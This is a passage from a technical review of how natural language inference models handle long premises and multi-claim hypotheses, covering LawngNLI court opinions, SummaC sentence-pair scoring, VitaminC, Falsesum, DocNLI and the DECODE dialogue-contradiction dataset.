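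That test is inconclusive. Mishra and colleagues deliberately chose examples on which the RACE model scored about 50%, below its usual 73.6% on CosmosQA, so the sample probably contained unusually many bad conversions. And if clumsy wording can lower the RACE model's accuracy by 22 points on these questions, it may lower the MultiNLI model's by as much or more, since that model never trained on such sentences. They did not test the MultiNLI model on the rewritten hypotheses.

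### The same court case at two lengths

A cleaner test would keep the hypothesis, the subject and the label fixed and change only the premise. *LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) came close to this with US court opinions. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often summarize what it decided in a short note in parentheses. *LawngNLI* uses these notes as hypotheses. The short premise is the pages the judge cited, and the long premise is the court's whole majority opinion.

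A judge's note normally follows from the case it describes, so every pair began as an entailment. Bruno and Roth turned a third of the pairs into contradictions by adding or removing a negation, and a third into neutral pairs by matching the note with a similar but unrelated opinion. They paired every hypothesis with its negated version so that negation would not reveal the label. When two people independently agreed on a label for a long-premise pair, their label matched the automatic label 88.8% of the time.

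The part of the dataset that Bruno and Roth used in their experiments has a median length of 711 tokens for short premises and 2,339 for long ones. They fine-tuned models on either short or long premises and tested them all on long ones. In some tests, they first used a filter called BM25 to pick the five paragraphs whose words best matched the hypothesis. The table shows four models that had already trained on ANLI. Longformer and BigBird are designed for long texts and could read up to 4,096 tokens here. ALBERT and BART have shorter limits.

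| Model | Short-trained, whole opinion | Short-trained, cut to 512 tokens | Short-trained, five paragraphs | Long-trained, whole opinion | Long-trained, five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 74.2 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 85.3 |
| BART | 66.4 | 67.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| Longformer | 56.2 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| BigBird | 61.3 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 82.9 |

Of all the versions Bruno and Roth tried, the best model trained without long premises scored 82.5%, and the best trained with them scored 87.5%. They conclude that, at least in law, the best results require large datasets of long premises.

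Both of these models used the filter, so the five-point difference doesn't measure how well models read long texts. The better one trained on five paragraphs from each long opinion and never had to read a whole opinion at once. It gained practice with the paragraphs that a word-matching filter selects, which may be less relevant than the pages a judge selects. In the table, filtering alone raised the short-trained models' accuracy by 7 to 15 points, and training on filtered opinions added another 4 to 8. So most of the recoverable loss came from irrelevant or missing text, and models could avoid that loss without any long-premise training.

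Bruno and Roth note that the pages a judge cites may differ from the full opinion in more than length. A cited page may state the court's conclusion directly, for example, while the full opinion also discusses arguments that the court rejected. They argue that short and long texts in other fields probably differ in similar ways, so the comparison is still realistic. They caution that they have shown the need for long-premise training only in law.

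Unfamiliar material seems to matter more than length in this dataset. With ANLI training but no training on court opinions, ALBERT scored 55.1% on short premises and 50.1% on long ones. After training on opinions of the matching length, it scored 88.2% and 78.9%, a gain of 33 points even on the short premises. The comparison is imperfect because over half of the "short" premises exceed ALBERT's 512-token limit, and because training on the dataset also teaches a model the dataset's artifacts. Models that saw only the hypotheses reached about 54%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

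### How a long premise leads to errors

The simplest cause is truncation. The software usually discards the end of a premise that exceeds the input limit. A model that never receives the relevant clause should answer "neutral," which is correct for the text it received but wrong for the whole document. Articles in FactCC average 546 words, already too long for RoBERTa's 512-token limit. But the RACE model had the same limit and scored 86.6%, so truncation cannot explain most of the MultiNLI model's failure.

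The cost of truncation depends on how well a model uses the evidence it receives. Let $t$ be the share of examples whose evidence falls outside the input limit, and let $a_{\text{seen}}$ and $a_{\text{cut}}$ be the model's accuracy when the evidence is inside or outside it. Then

$$\text{Acc} = (1-t)\,a_{\text{seen}} + t\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

Raising the input limit lowers $t$, which helps only to the extent that $a_{\text{seen}}$ exceeds $a_{\text{cut}}$. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured both quantities for Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya is not an NLI model, but it is built the same way, on ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style encoder. Khan and T placed short passages at chosen positions in 1,800-token documents, filled the rest with neutral office notices, and varied the input limit from 512 to 2,048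 tokens.

Laya scored 26.4% when the token limit cut off the passage, about the same as guessing (27.0%), and only 38.5% when the passage fit within the limit. Its average confidence was 0.57 in both cases, so a user could not tell from the confidence scores that the evidence was missing. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved accuracy by only 6.2 points. After Khan and T fine-tuned Laya on long documents, it scored 68.4% on passages within the limit, and the same increase in the limit raised accuracy by 21.6 points.

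Laya's low score on passages that were not cut off is due to the other text in the document. It scored 60% when the passage came first and 38% when 100 tokens of office notices came before it. Adding more text after the passage made no difference, which fits the Stress Test result that meaningless words at the end of a premise did not affect BERT. Fine-tuning Laya on long documents reduced the effect of notices like those in its training data and, to a lesser extent, of encyclopedia sentences. It did not help when the surrounding text resembled the passages. These documents are artificial, so the exact figures may not hold for real ones.

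Longformer's results on court opinions show a similar effect in real text. The model trained on short texts scored 56.2% when it read whole opinions and 65.2% when Bruno and Roth cut them to 512 tokens. Removing most of each opinion discarded some evidence, but accuracy rose because it also removed a lot of distracting text.

Distracting passages can also point to the wrong answer. In one LawngNLI case, parents sued a city that had refused to lower the speed limit on the street where their son died. The hypothesis is that the city did not actively create or increase the danger. According to the opinion, the city knew of the risk and "intentionally chose not to heed this warning," which seems to contradict the hypothesis, but the court found for the city. The correct label is entailment. To reach it, a reader has to combine the rule that liability requires an "affirmative act" with a later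 statement that managing traffic is too indirect to count as one.

Splitting a premise into sentences also helps less when the evidence is spread out like this, because no single sentence supports the hypothesis. In a RACE-style example from Mishra and colleagues, a father and son fail to catch any fish, help a man whose truck is stuck, and accept some fish from him as thanks. They pretend to have caught the fish, until the mother asks how they also managed to clean and freeze them. The hypothesis that the trip became a family legend because the two made fools of themselves in front of her depends on the whole story.

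Sentences also refer back to one another. In the story, "this fellow" gave them the fish, and a reader can tell only from earlier sentences that he is the man with the truck. Dialogue relies heavily on such references, and on questions and replies that make little sense apart. This is probably why splitting DREAM's dialogues into sentences lowered the MultiNLI model's accuracy from 67.8% to 42.3%, even though splitting helped on news articles.

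### Encoders with longer input limits

Since late 2024, encoders such as ModernBERT have accepted up to 8,192 tokens, so many documents no longer need to be truncated, but longer inputs have not always improved claim checking. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Heil and Pramov, 2025) used ModernBERT to judge numerical claims and compared a 256-token input with one piece of evidence per question to a 1,024-token input with up to three. Macro F1 on validation data was 0.52 for both, although the model fit the training data better with the longer input. Heil and Pramov suspect that their search system found weak evidence, in which case adding more would not help.

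*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) tested models on book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens. The hypotheses were chapter summaries, and GPT-4o had added a false sentence to about half of them. Longformer and another long-input model could barely tell the altered summaries from the originals, even after training on 5,653 examples. The team's own model, which encodes the text in chunks and learns how to combine them, had a reported balanced accuracy of 67.2%. That figure is doubtful because the model's reported precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy below 60%.

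Models with the same input limit can also perform very differently. *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) compares Polish encoders that accept about 8,000 tokens on five long-document tasks, one of which tests whether claims are consistent with a plot summary. The paper's smaller model averaged 77.2, against 67.5 for an older RoBERTa-based model with more parameters. The averages mostly reflect legal classification, but the gap between them shows that a model's design and pre-training affect how well it uses a long input.

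Models need a higher input limit for very long documents. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended an encoder's limit to 32,000 tokens and trained it to mark unsupported words in a chatbot's answer. They tested it on documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, with errors inserted into half of the answers. A model limited to 8,000 tokens had to truncate 95% of the examples and found only 6% of the errors, while the extended model found 55%. The 8,000-token model apparently accepted statements without having received the relevant evidence, whereas truncation should lead a careful reader to flag too many statements as unsupported.

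Even with the whole document available, the extended model missed almost half of the errors. The team separately tested whether their encoder could use a word from earlier in a text to fill in a missing one. It did so reliably when the words were up to about 2,000 tokens apart, but struggled at 4,000 or more, even though its input limit was far higher.

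## News summaries checked against whole articles: the SummaC experiments

News articles are much shorter than these documents, and many fit within a 512-token limit. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) gives average lengths of 519 tokens for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 361 for those in XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries. NLI models still did badly when researchers first used them to find errors in machine-written summaries of such articles. Researchers have variously blamed the articles' length, their subject matter and the kinds of errors summarization programs make.

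### Early failures

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tried to use NLI models to pick the most accurate of several versions of a summary generated by a summarization program. Crowdworkers had found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of the summaries from three programs. One program wrote that Prince George was due to give birth, because it had attached his name to a clause about his mother.

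Falke and colleagues rated each summary by scoring its sentences against every sentence of the article, keeping the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averaging these scores. They tested this on 107 articles, each with five summaries, of which at least one was correct and at least one was not. The summary that the summarization program ranked first contained an error 42.1% of the time. Choosing summaries with BERT, trained on MultiNLI, cut this to 28.0%, but the Decomposable Attention model, trained on SNLI, raised it to 51.4%, about the same as choosing at random. In a final test on 100 other articles, for which BERT was not available, ESIM raised the error rate from 26% to 29%, a difference of only three summaries.

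The models compared only one sentence with another, so long premises cannot explain these results. One article sentence reports that a house built for a former Australian prime minister opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave an entailment score of at least 96% to a summary sentence claiming that the home "was built for inspection". Nearly every word of the summary sentence appears in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on word overlap, as they do on HANS. They also thought that news might differ too much from the training data.

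Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used the whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. On their test set, FactCC, BERT had a balanced accuracy of 51.5% after training on MultiNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER, barely better than guessing. They had removed the neutral examples from both training sets, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. A summary claim that the article never mentions is an error, but NLI labels it neutral, so the models had never trained on such cases. This was probably not the main problem, because Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, kept the neutral examples and their RoBERTa model still scored only 57.9% on FactCC.

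Kryściński and colleagues attributed the failure to the difference between the training data and news, and to errors peculiar to summarization programs. For new training data, they took single sentences from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and altered them by rule. They translated sentences into another language and back to produce true paraphrases, and swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added a negation, to produce false statements. BERT trained on about a million of these sentences, each paired with its whole article, scored 74.2%.

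This model also did better on single sentences. Falke and colleagues had collected 373 article sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. BERT trained on MultiNLI chose the incorrect summary sentence 35.9% of the time, Kryściński and colleagues' model 30.0%, and people 16.1%. The model had therefore learned something about news or summary errors from its new training data, as well as how to handle a long premise.

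### Scoring every pair of sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued instead in *SUMMAC* that the main problem was granularity. NLI models learn from pairs of sentences, so they should also judge pairs of sentences. Their main example has a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article does not support. An NLI model given the whole article and the whole summary assigned a probability of 0.91 to entailment.

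Their method, SummaC, runs the model on each of the 12 sentence pairs instead. If $E_{ij}$ is the entailment score with article sentence $i$ as the premise and summary sentence $j$ as the hypothesis, the scores form a matrix with a row for each article sentence and a column for each summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
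| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, which comes from the article sentence that best supports that summary sentence. It then averages these scores over the $N$ summary sentences:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

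Here the column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

Averaging can hide a single error in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is still 0.89. Taking the lowest of the column maxima would expose the error, but Laban and colleagues found that this lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. A likely reason is that one mistakenly low score is then enough to get an accurate summary classified as inconsistent.

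SummaC succeeded where Falke and colleagues had failed two years earlier because the underlying models had improved. Both used this same formula, so splitting the texts cannot explain the difference. Zero-shot SummaC scored 56.9% with the Decomposable Attention model and 70.9% with a large pre-trained model trained on MultiNLI.

The maximum is also sensitive to false alarms, as in the contract experiments. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all the scores in a column. It sorts them into bins of equal width and counts how many fall in each. With five bins, the scores for the first summary sentence give the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, and those for the third give 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small convolutional layer then turns the counts into a score for the summary sentence, in effect as a weighted sum:

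$$z_j = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k\, h_{jk}$$

Here $h_{jk}$ is the count in bin $k$ for summary sentence $j$, and the summary's score is the average of the $z_j$. Laban and colleagues used $H = 50$ bins and learned the weights $w_k$ from 10,000 examples that Kryściński and colleagues had generated with rules. They did not change the NLI model.

### Results on six datasets

To test SummaC, Laban and colleagues combined six collections of news summaries that people had checked for errors, and reduced all the labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent". One collection, CoGenSumm, contains Falke and colleagues' summaries. *Thomson* (2026) includes CoGenSumm and another of the six, XSumFaith, in its tests of large language models. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. QuestEval, the best earlier method, generates questions from the article and the summary and compares the answers found in each.

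| Dataset | Share consistent | MultiNLI model, whole texts | QuestEval | SummaC, zero-shot | SummaC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 49.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 10.2 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 85.0 | 61.3 | 66.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 90.6 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 33.2 | 63.6 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
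| Mean | – | 61.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

The learned version got its highest score, 89.5%, on FactCC, whose creators also made the examples used to train the version's weights. It did worse than the zero-shot version on CoGenSumm. Polytope is an unreliable test because only about 42 of its 634 test summaries are consistent, yet they count for half of the balanced accuracy.

Laban and colleagues also used labelled validation examples to choose a separate cut-off for each method on each dataset. Someone checking a new kind of summary might have no such examples and could get worse results. The cut-offs do not explain SummaC's lead, because its learned version scored 77.8% on ROC AUC, which needs no cut-off, while QuestEval scored 73.6%.

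The datasets also differ in what counts as an error. In SummEval, a summary is consistent only if all three annotators gave it the top rating, while FRANK requires only a majority to find no error. In XSumFaith, information missing from the article counts as an error even if it is true. That rule suits NLI, where such information is neutral rather than entailed.

### Changing the size of the units

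The MultiNLI model in that table differs from SummaC in its training data as well as its granularity, because SummaC's default model had also trained on VitaminC. A separate experiment varied the size of the text units while keeping the model fixed. Laban and colleagues divided the articles into paragraphs, blocks of two sentences or single sentences, and the summaries into single sentences. They also tested both texts undivided. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over the six datasets:

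| Article unit | Summary unit | MultiNLI, zero-shot | MultiNLI, learned | MultiNLI + VitaminC, zero-shot | MultiNLI + VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
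| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Whole | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

With zero-shot scoring, the MultiNLI model scores 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. The 13.9-point gain may be too high, since Laban and colleagues report 61.3% elsewhere for a MultiNLI model on whole texts and do not explain the difference. Dividing only the summary into sentences adds one point and dividing only the article adds 2.3, so most of the gain requires dividing both. A single article sentence can rarely support a whole summary, and when only the summary is divided, the premise is still long.

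In the rows with single summary sentences, only the length of the premise changes. The MultiNLI model scores 57.4% when the premise is the whole article, 65.2% when it is a paragraph, and 71.2% when it is two sentences. This is consistent with models trained on short premises doing poorly on long ones.

The model also trained on VitaminC doesn't fit that explanation. It scores 72.1% both on whole texts and on sentence pairs. When the summary is split into single sentences, the model does slightly better with the whole article (73.1%) than with one article sentence at a time (72.1%). Premise length made almost no difference, although the model had never trained on anything as long as a news article.

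### Training on nearly identical evidence

VitaminC's premises are short, like MultiNLI's. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the dataset from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. For each edit, annotators tried to write one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. One edit updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that sales exceeded 5 million, and the new one supports it.

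The dataset has 325,724 pairs of this kind. Another 163,180 come from FEVER, with evidence that annotators altered to support a false claim or refute a true one. Because the same claim appears with opposite labels, a model cannot learn the label from the claim alone. Word overlap does not help much either, because the two versions of the evidence share nearly all their words.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay measured how often a model changed its verdict on a claim when they replaced the evidence with the contrasting version. ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT, changed its verdict on 63.4% of claims after training on MultiNLI and on 89.8% after training on both datasets. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 88.9% to 89.0%, so the in-domain score again did not reflect a large difference in how models use the premise.

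This suggests a different reason for the MultiNLI model's trouble with long premises. The model may already take word overlap as a sign of entailment, and long articles may cause errors mainly by increasing that overlap. A news article contains many of the words in a typical summary of it, whether or not the summary is accurate, so a longer premise would make more false statements look supported. Dividing the article reduces the overlap, and training on VitaminC makes the model depend on it less.

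Laban and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their two models differ in architecture as well as training data. The MultiNLI model is RoBERTa-large, while the one also trained on VitaminC is ALBERT-xlarge. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay found that ALBERT's design improves robustness. Training an ALBERT-xlarge only on MultiNLI and testing it on whole articles would show how much of the 15.7-point gap comes from VitaminC.

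Training on VitaminC does not always make splitting unnecessary, either. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini also used an ALBERT-xlarge trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC. On XSum summaries, its ROC AUC was 72.8% with the whole article and 70.3% with SummaC's zero-shot method. On CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, it was 64.4% with the whole article and 74.5% with SummaC's method. CNN and *Daily Mail* articles are more likely to exceed the model's input limit, and the whole-article method cut such articles into chunks and averaged the scores, so a claim supported in only one chunk would receive a low score. Averaging may not fully explain the gap, though, because it did little harm on government reports of about 2,000 tokens, where the two methods scored 79.2% and 79.4%.

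### Training on false summaries

Utama and colleagues kept the whole article as the premise and changed the training data instead. Their program, Falsesum, turns correct summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles into plausible false ones. It extracts the actions, people and things mentioned in an article and its summary, then blanks out some of them in a summary sentence. A T5 language model learns to fill the blanks from a shuffled list that includes the missing phrases. To produce false summaries, Falsesum removes the correct phrases from the list, so the model usually fills the blanks with wrong ones. From a sentence about two Pennsylvania judges who pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges, it produced "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

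In a second mode, the model invents details that are not in the article. Some of the examples it produces are accidentally true. Utama and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that 86% of those assembled from the article and 81% of those with invented details were in fact false.

RoBERTa-base was trained on MultiNLI, either alone or with 100,000 examples from another dataset, and tested on four collections of summaries. The mean score averages the results from all four, using balanced accuracy for three and, for Falke and colleagues' ranking test, how often the model ranks a correct summary first. Guessing would give a mean score of about 50%.

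| Training data | Premise | FactCC | Mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Single sentences | 72.1 | 66.6 |
| MultiNLI | Article | 57.9 | 52.7 |
| MultiNLI + ANLI | Article | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| MultiNLI + DocNLI | Article | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| MultiNLI + rule-made examples | Article | 73.9 | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI + Falsesum | Article | 83.5 | 74.2 |

Utama and colleagues report means of 51.4 for MultiNLI alone and 69.0 for the rule-made examples, but the four scores behind each mean average 52.7 and 68.7. Whichever averages are used, Falsesum added more than 20 points and beat splitting the articles by 7.5.

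ANLI and DocNLI both have longer premises than MultiNLI but raised the mean by less than three points, so Utama and colleagues doubt that length is the primary issue. ANLI is weak evidence for this because its premises average only 80 tokens. DocNLI is stronger evidence because its premises are as long as news articles. However, its hypotheses often contain several sentences, while those in most of these tests contain only one. DocNLI also has strong annotation artifacts, which let RoBERTa label 78.5% of its examples correctly without the premise. But RoBERTa could label even more of the rule-made examples that way (82.2%), and training on those helped a great deal.

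The 5.5-point difference between Falsesum and the rule-made examples probably comes from the kinds of false statement in each. It cannot be due to subject matter or length, because both sets come from the same news articles. The model trained on rule-made examples accepted nearly all summaries that copied most of their wording from the article, so it did little better than guessing on them. Falsesum's largest advantage was on these summaries.

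Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Leaving out the false summaries assembled from the article's own content lowered the score by 5.0 points, while leaving out those with invented details lowered it by 2.2. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the test sets, where errors of the first kind are more common. The result also fits the idea that models need to see false statements made of familiar words. But pairing a true and a false version of each summary, which is central to VitaminC, mattered less here, as including only one version lowered the score by 1.1 points.

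Training on news may not be necessary, since Mishra and colleagues' RACE model scored 86.6% on FactCC without it. RACE is a reading test, and the wrong answers in such tests often reuse details from the passage, so models trained on it may similarly learn that shared wording doesn't mean the passage supports a claim. Its passages are also long, which could help explain the score.

### Facts spread over several sentences

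Splitting an article can separate facts that a reader needs to combine, as with Mishra and colleagues' stories and dialogues. Kryściński and colleagues and Laban and colleagues both raised this concern about summaries. In the SummaC experiment, pairs of article sentences scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than single sentences with both models and both scoring methods.

Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini estimated from word overlap that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine content from more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences, so dividing the text into paragraphs would often separate them too. In 64% of such cases in government reports and 71% in chemistry papers, the window had to cover at least 15 sentences.

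One XSum summary reports that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge against a pilots' strike that could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the legal challenge in one sentence and the strike in another, but neither sentence supports the whole summary, and the article never gives the figure of 1,000 flights. Every article sentence received a low score. This was the right result for an unsupported summary, but the score would probably have been low even if the article had contained the figure.

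Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini developed InFusE to keep the premise short without fixing its length. It ranks the article sentences by how well they match a summary sentence and adds them to the premise one at a time. It stops when another sentence would no longer lower the model's neutral score, which suggests that the new sentence does not help show whether the article supports or contradicts the summary sentence. Compared with zero-shot SummaC, InFusE raised ROC AUC from 70.3% to 73.4% on XSum and from 74.5% to 76.2% on CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On summaries of meetings it reached only 52.2%, close to guessing, so choosing better premises does not solve every problem with unfamiliar text.

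A wider context helps only if the model uses it. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein gave several checkers one retrieved sentence from a long source, then added up to two neighbouring sentences on each side. On summaries of European human rights judgments, zero-shot SummaC's average score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for AlignScore, a checker trained on a wider range of tasks, rose from 0.36 to 0.64. Nobody had labelled these summaries for accuracy, so the higher scores may not be more correct, but SummaC's NLI model evidently made little use of the extra sentences. Some newer checkers have returned to using whole documents. For example, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses, compares each summary sentence with the entire source.

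## Inputs that make many statements: long hypotheses, conversations and long answers

A news summary is usually a few sentences long, and a model can check it one sentence at a time. Developers also want to check longer texts, such as chatbot answers, conversations and company rulebooks. These texts differ from NLI training pairs in length and in other ways.

In a typical example from DocNLI, the premise is a news article about Britain's Serious Fraud Office, and the hypothesis is a two-sentence summary. The first sentence says that the office has reportedly dropped an investigation into three businessmen, which the article supports. The second says that a spokesman could not "confirm or deny" that there had been an inquiry, but the article quotes the spokesman calling the investigation active. The whole hypothesis is labeled "not entailed", although the article supports half of it. Hypotheses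 in SNLI and MultiNLI are short and tend to make one main claim, so their training sets contain few examples that mix supported and unsupported claims.

Sentences in a long text may refer back to one another, as in long premises. Most statements in a long text also have no bearing on most of the others, so nearly all pairs of them are neutral, compared with only a third of pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI.

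### Long hypotheses in DocNLI

Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built *DocNLI* from ANLI, the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and three collections of news summaries. A human-written summary counts as entailed by its article. To make false summaries, they replaced eight words with a language model's guesses, swapped five names, dates or similar details, or replaced a sentence with generated text. They checked 200 of these altered summaries and found that none were true.

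RoBERTa could often recognise the altered summaries without the article. To break the link between alteration and the label "not entailed", Yin and colleagues added training pairs in which an altered summary is entailed, because the premise is the same summary with one more sentence. In other new pairs, a genuine summary is not entailed, because the premise is an altered version of it. A hypothesis-only model then had an F1 for entailment of .220 on the test set, about what a program would get by labelling every pair "entailed". Utama and colleagues' hypothesis-only accuracy of 78.5% does not necessarily conflict with this low F1, because only 12% of DocNLI's test pairs are entailed. A program that always answers "not entailed" is right 88% of the time but has an F1 of zero.

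Schuster and colleagues tested SENTLI, their model trained on five general datasets, on DocNLI without the ANLI pairs. They gave it the whole premise and the whole hypothesis at once.

| Model | Trained on DocNLI? | F1 for entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | .199 |
| SENTLI, cut-off of 0.5 | No | .345 |
| SENTLI, adjusted cut-off | No | .408 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | .613 |
| T5-large | Yes | .618 |

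SENTLI is also a T5-large model, so its shortfall is .273. Adjusting the cut-off using fewer than 500 labelled pairs removed just under a quarter of that shortfall.

SENTLI's F1 fell as the hypotheses got longer. Schuster and colleagues suggest that longer hypotheses are more ambiguous because they probably make several claims that a reader could question. Models trained on DocNLI also did worse on longer hypotheses, so unfamiliarity with long hypotheses cannot be the only reason.

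The short and long hypotheses also differ in source. Apart from ANLI, SQuAD is the only source of single-sentence hypotheses, and its premises come from Wikipedia. The longer hypotheses are news summaries, which contain different kinds of false statement and may have a different share of entailed pairs. That share affects F1 even if the model's error rates stay the same. A model that accepts 80% of entailed hypotheses and 20% of the others has an F1 of .80 if half the pairs are entailed, but only .49 if 12% are. Some of the decline may therefore come from the mix of labels.

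To isolate the effect of premise length, Schuster and colleagues looked at the 5,932 test pairs with hypotheses of at most 20 tokens. SENTLI did well on these even when the premise was much longer than those in its training data. Its F1 dropped sharply only near the input limit of 512 tokens.

For short hypotheses with premises longer than 512 tokens, SENTLI's F1 was .21. Scoring each premise sentence separately and keeping the highest entailment score raised F1 to as much as .41. Truncation is the obvious explanation for the low score, but these pairs may also come from different sources than the pairs with shorter premises. Most SQuAD passages are well under 512 tokens, so many of the longer premises are probably news articles.

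### How small error rates add up

A model that is usually right about single claims can still be unreliable on a text that makes many. Suppose a hypothesis makes eight claims, and the model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

To get all eight right 90% of the time, it would need to be 98.7% accurate on each claim.

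The verdict on a whole text can be right even when some of the separate judgements are wrong. Suppose a model judges each claim correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and a checker accepts a text only if the model finds all eight claims supported. The checker will accept 43% of texts that are entirely correct. If one claim is false, the checker misses the error only when the model accepts all eight claims, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9^7$, or about 5%. It therefore rejects about 95% of these texts, though often because the model misjudged a true claim. Under this rule, the typical mistake is to reject a correct text.

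Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model misunderstands a document's subject, it may misjudge several claims together. In the extreme case, where it gets all eight claims right or all eight wrong, it is right about the whole set 90% of the time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found a related pattern when models write answers, with accuracy on the next fact rising from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. Writing is a different task from judging, but the result is a reason to doubt that errors in judging a single text are independent.

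A text with only one error is harder to flag than a text with several, because a checker has fewer chances to find an error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose between fixed verdicts instead of writing text. Perplexity's model caught 57% of chatbot answers that had one passage unsupported by the source, and 96% of those with three or more. If it had an independent 57% chance of detecting each error, it would catch 92% of answers with three.

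Searching a text for contradictions is harder still, because each statement could conflict with any other. Among $n$ statements there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 30 statements make 435. Suppose two of these pairs are real contradictions. A model finds 90% of real contradictions, on average 1.8 of the two, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 433 pairs. The share of flagged pairs that are real is then about

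$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 433} = \frac{1.8}{10.46} \approx 17\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of contradictions and other pairs, the same model would be 94% accurate, and 98% of the pairs it flagged would be contradictions. In the 30-statement text, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4% for half of the flagged pairs to be contradictions.

This calculation assumes that the model judges each pair once and has the same false-alarm rate on all unrelated pairs. The model will probably raise more false alarms on statements about the same topic. The calculation does not assume that errors are independent, because the 17% is based on the average numbers of true and false alarms.

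### Contradictions in conversation

One chatbot told a user "I am a stay at home mom" and then, when asked how many children it had, said that it had none yet. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset for training and testing models that detect such contradictions. Crowdworkers continued existing conversations between people so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. These make up half of the dataset, and the other half is ordinary conversations. A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which contain a contradiction.

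The researchers compared two ways of using RoBERTa. In the whole-conversation version, the premise is everything said before the last message. In the pairwise version, the model compares the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score. The table shows percent accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. Dialogue NLI is an earlier dataset about speakers' personal details, built partly by automatic methods.

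| Training data | Input | Written by people | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Pairs | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Dialogue NLI | Pairs | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| ANLI, third round | Pairs | 81.6 | 70.5 |
| All four of these | Pairs | 86.7 | 77.4 |
| All four of these | Whole conversation | 84.4 | 61.9 |
| DECODE | Pairs | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| DECODE | Whole conversation | 96.9 | 70.0 |

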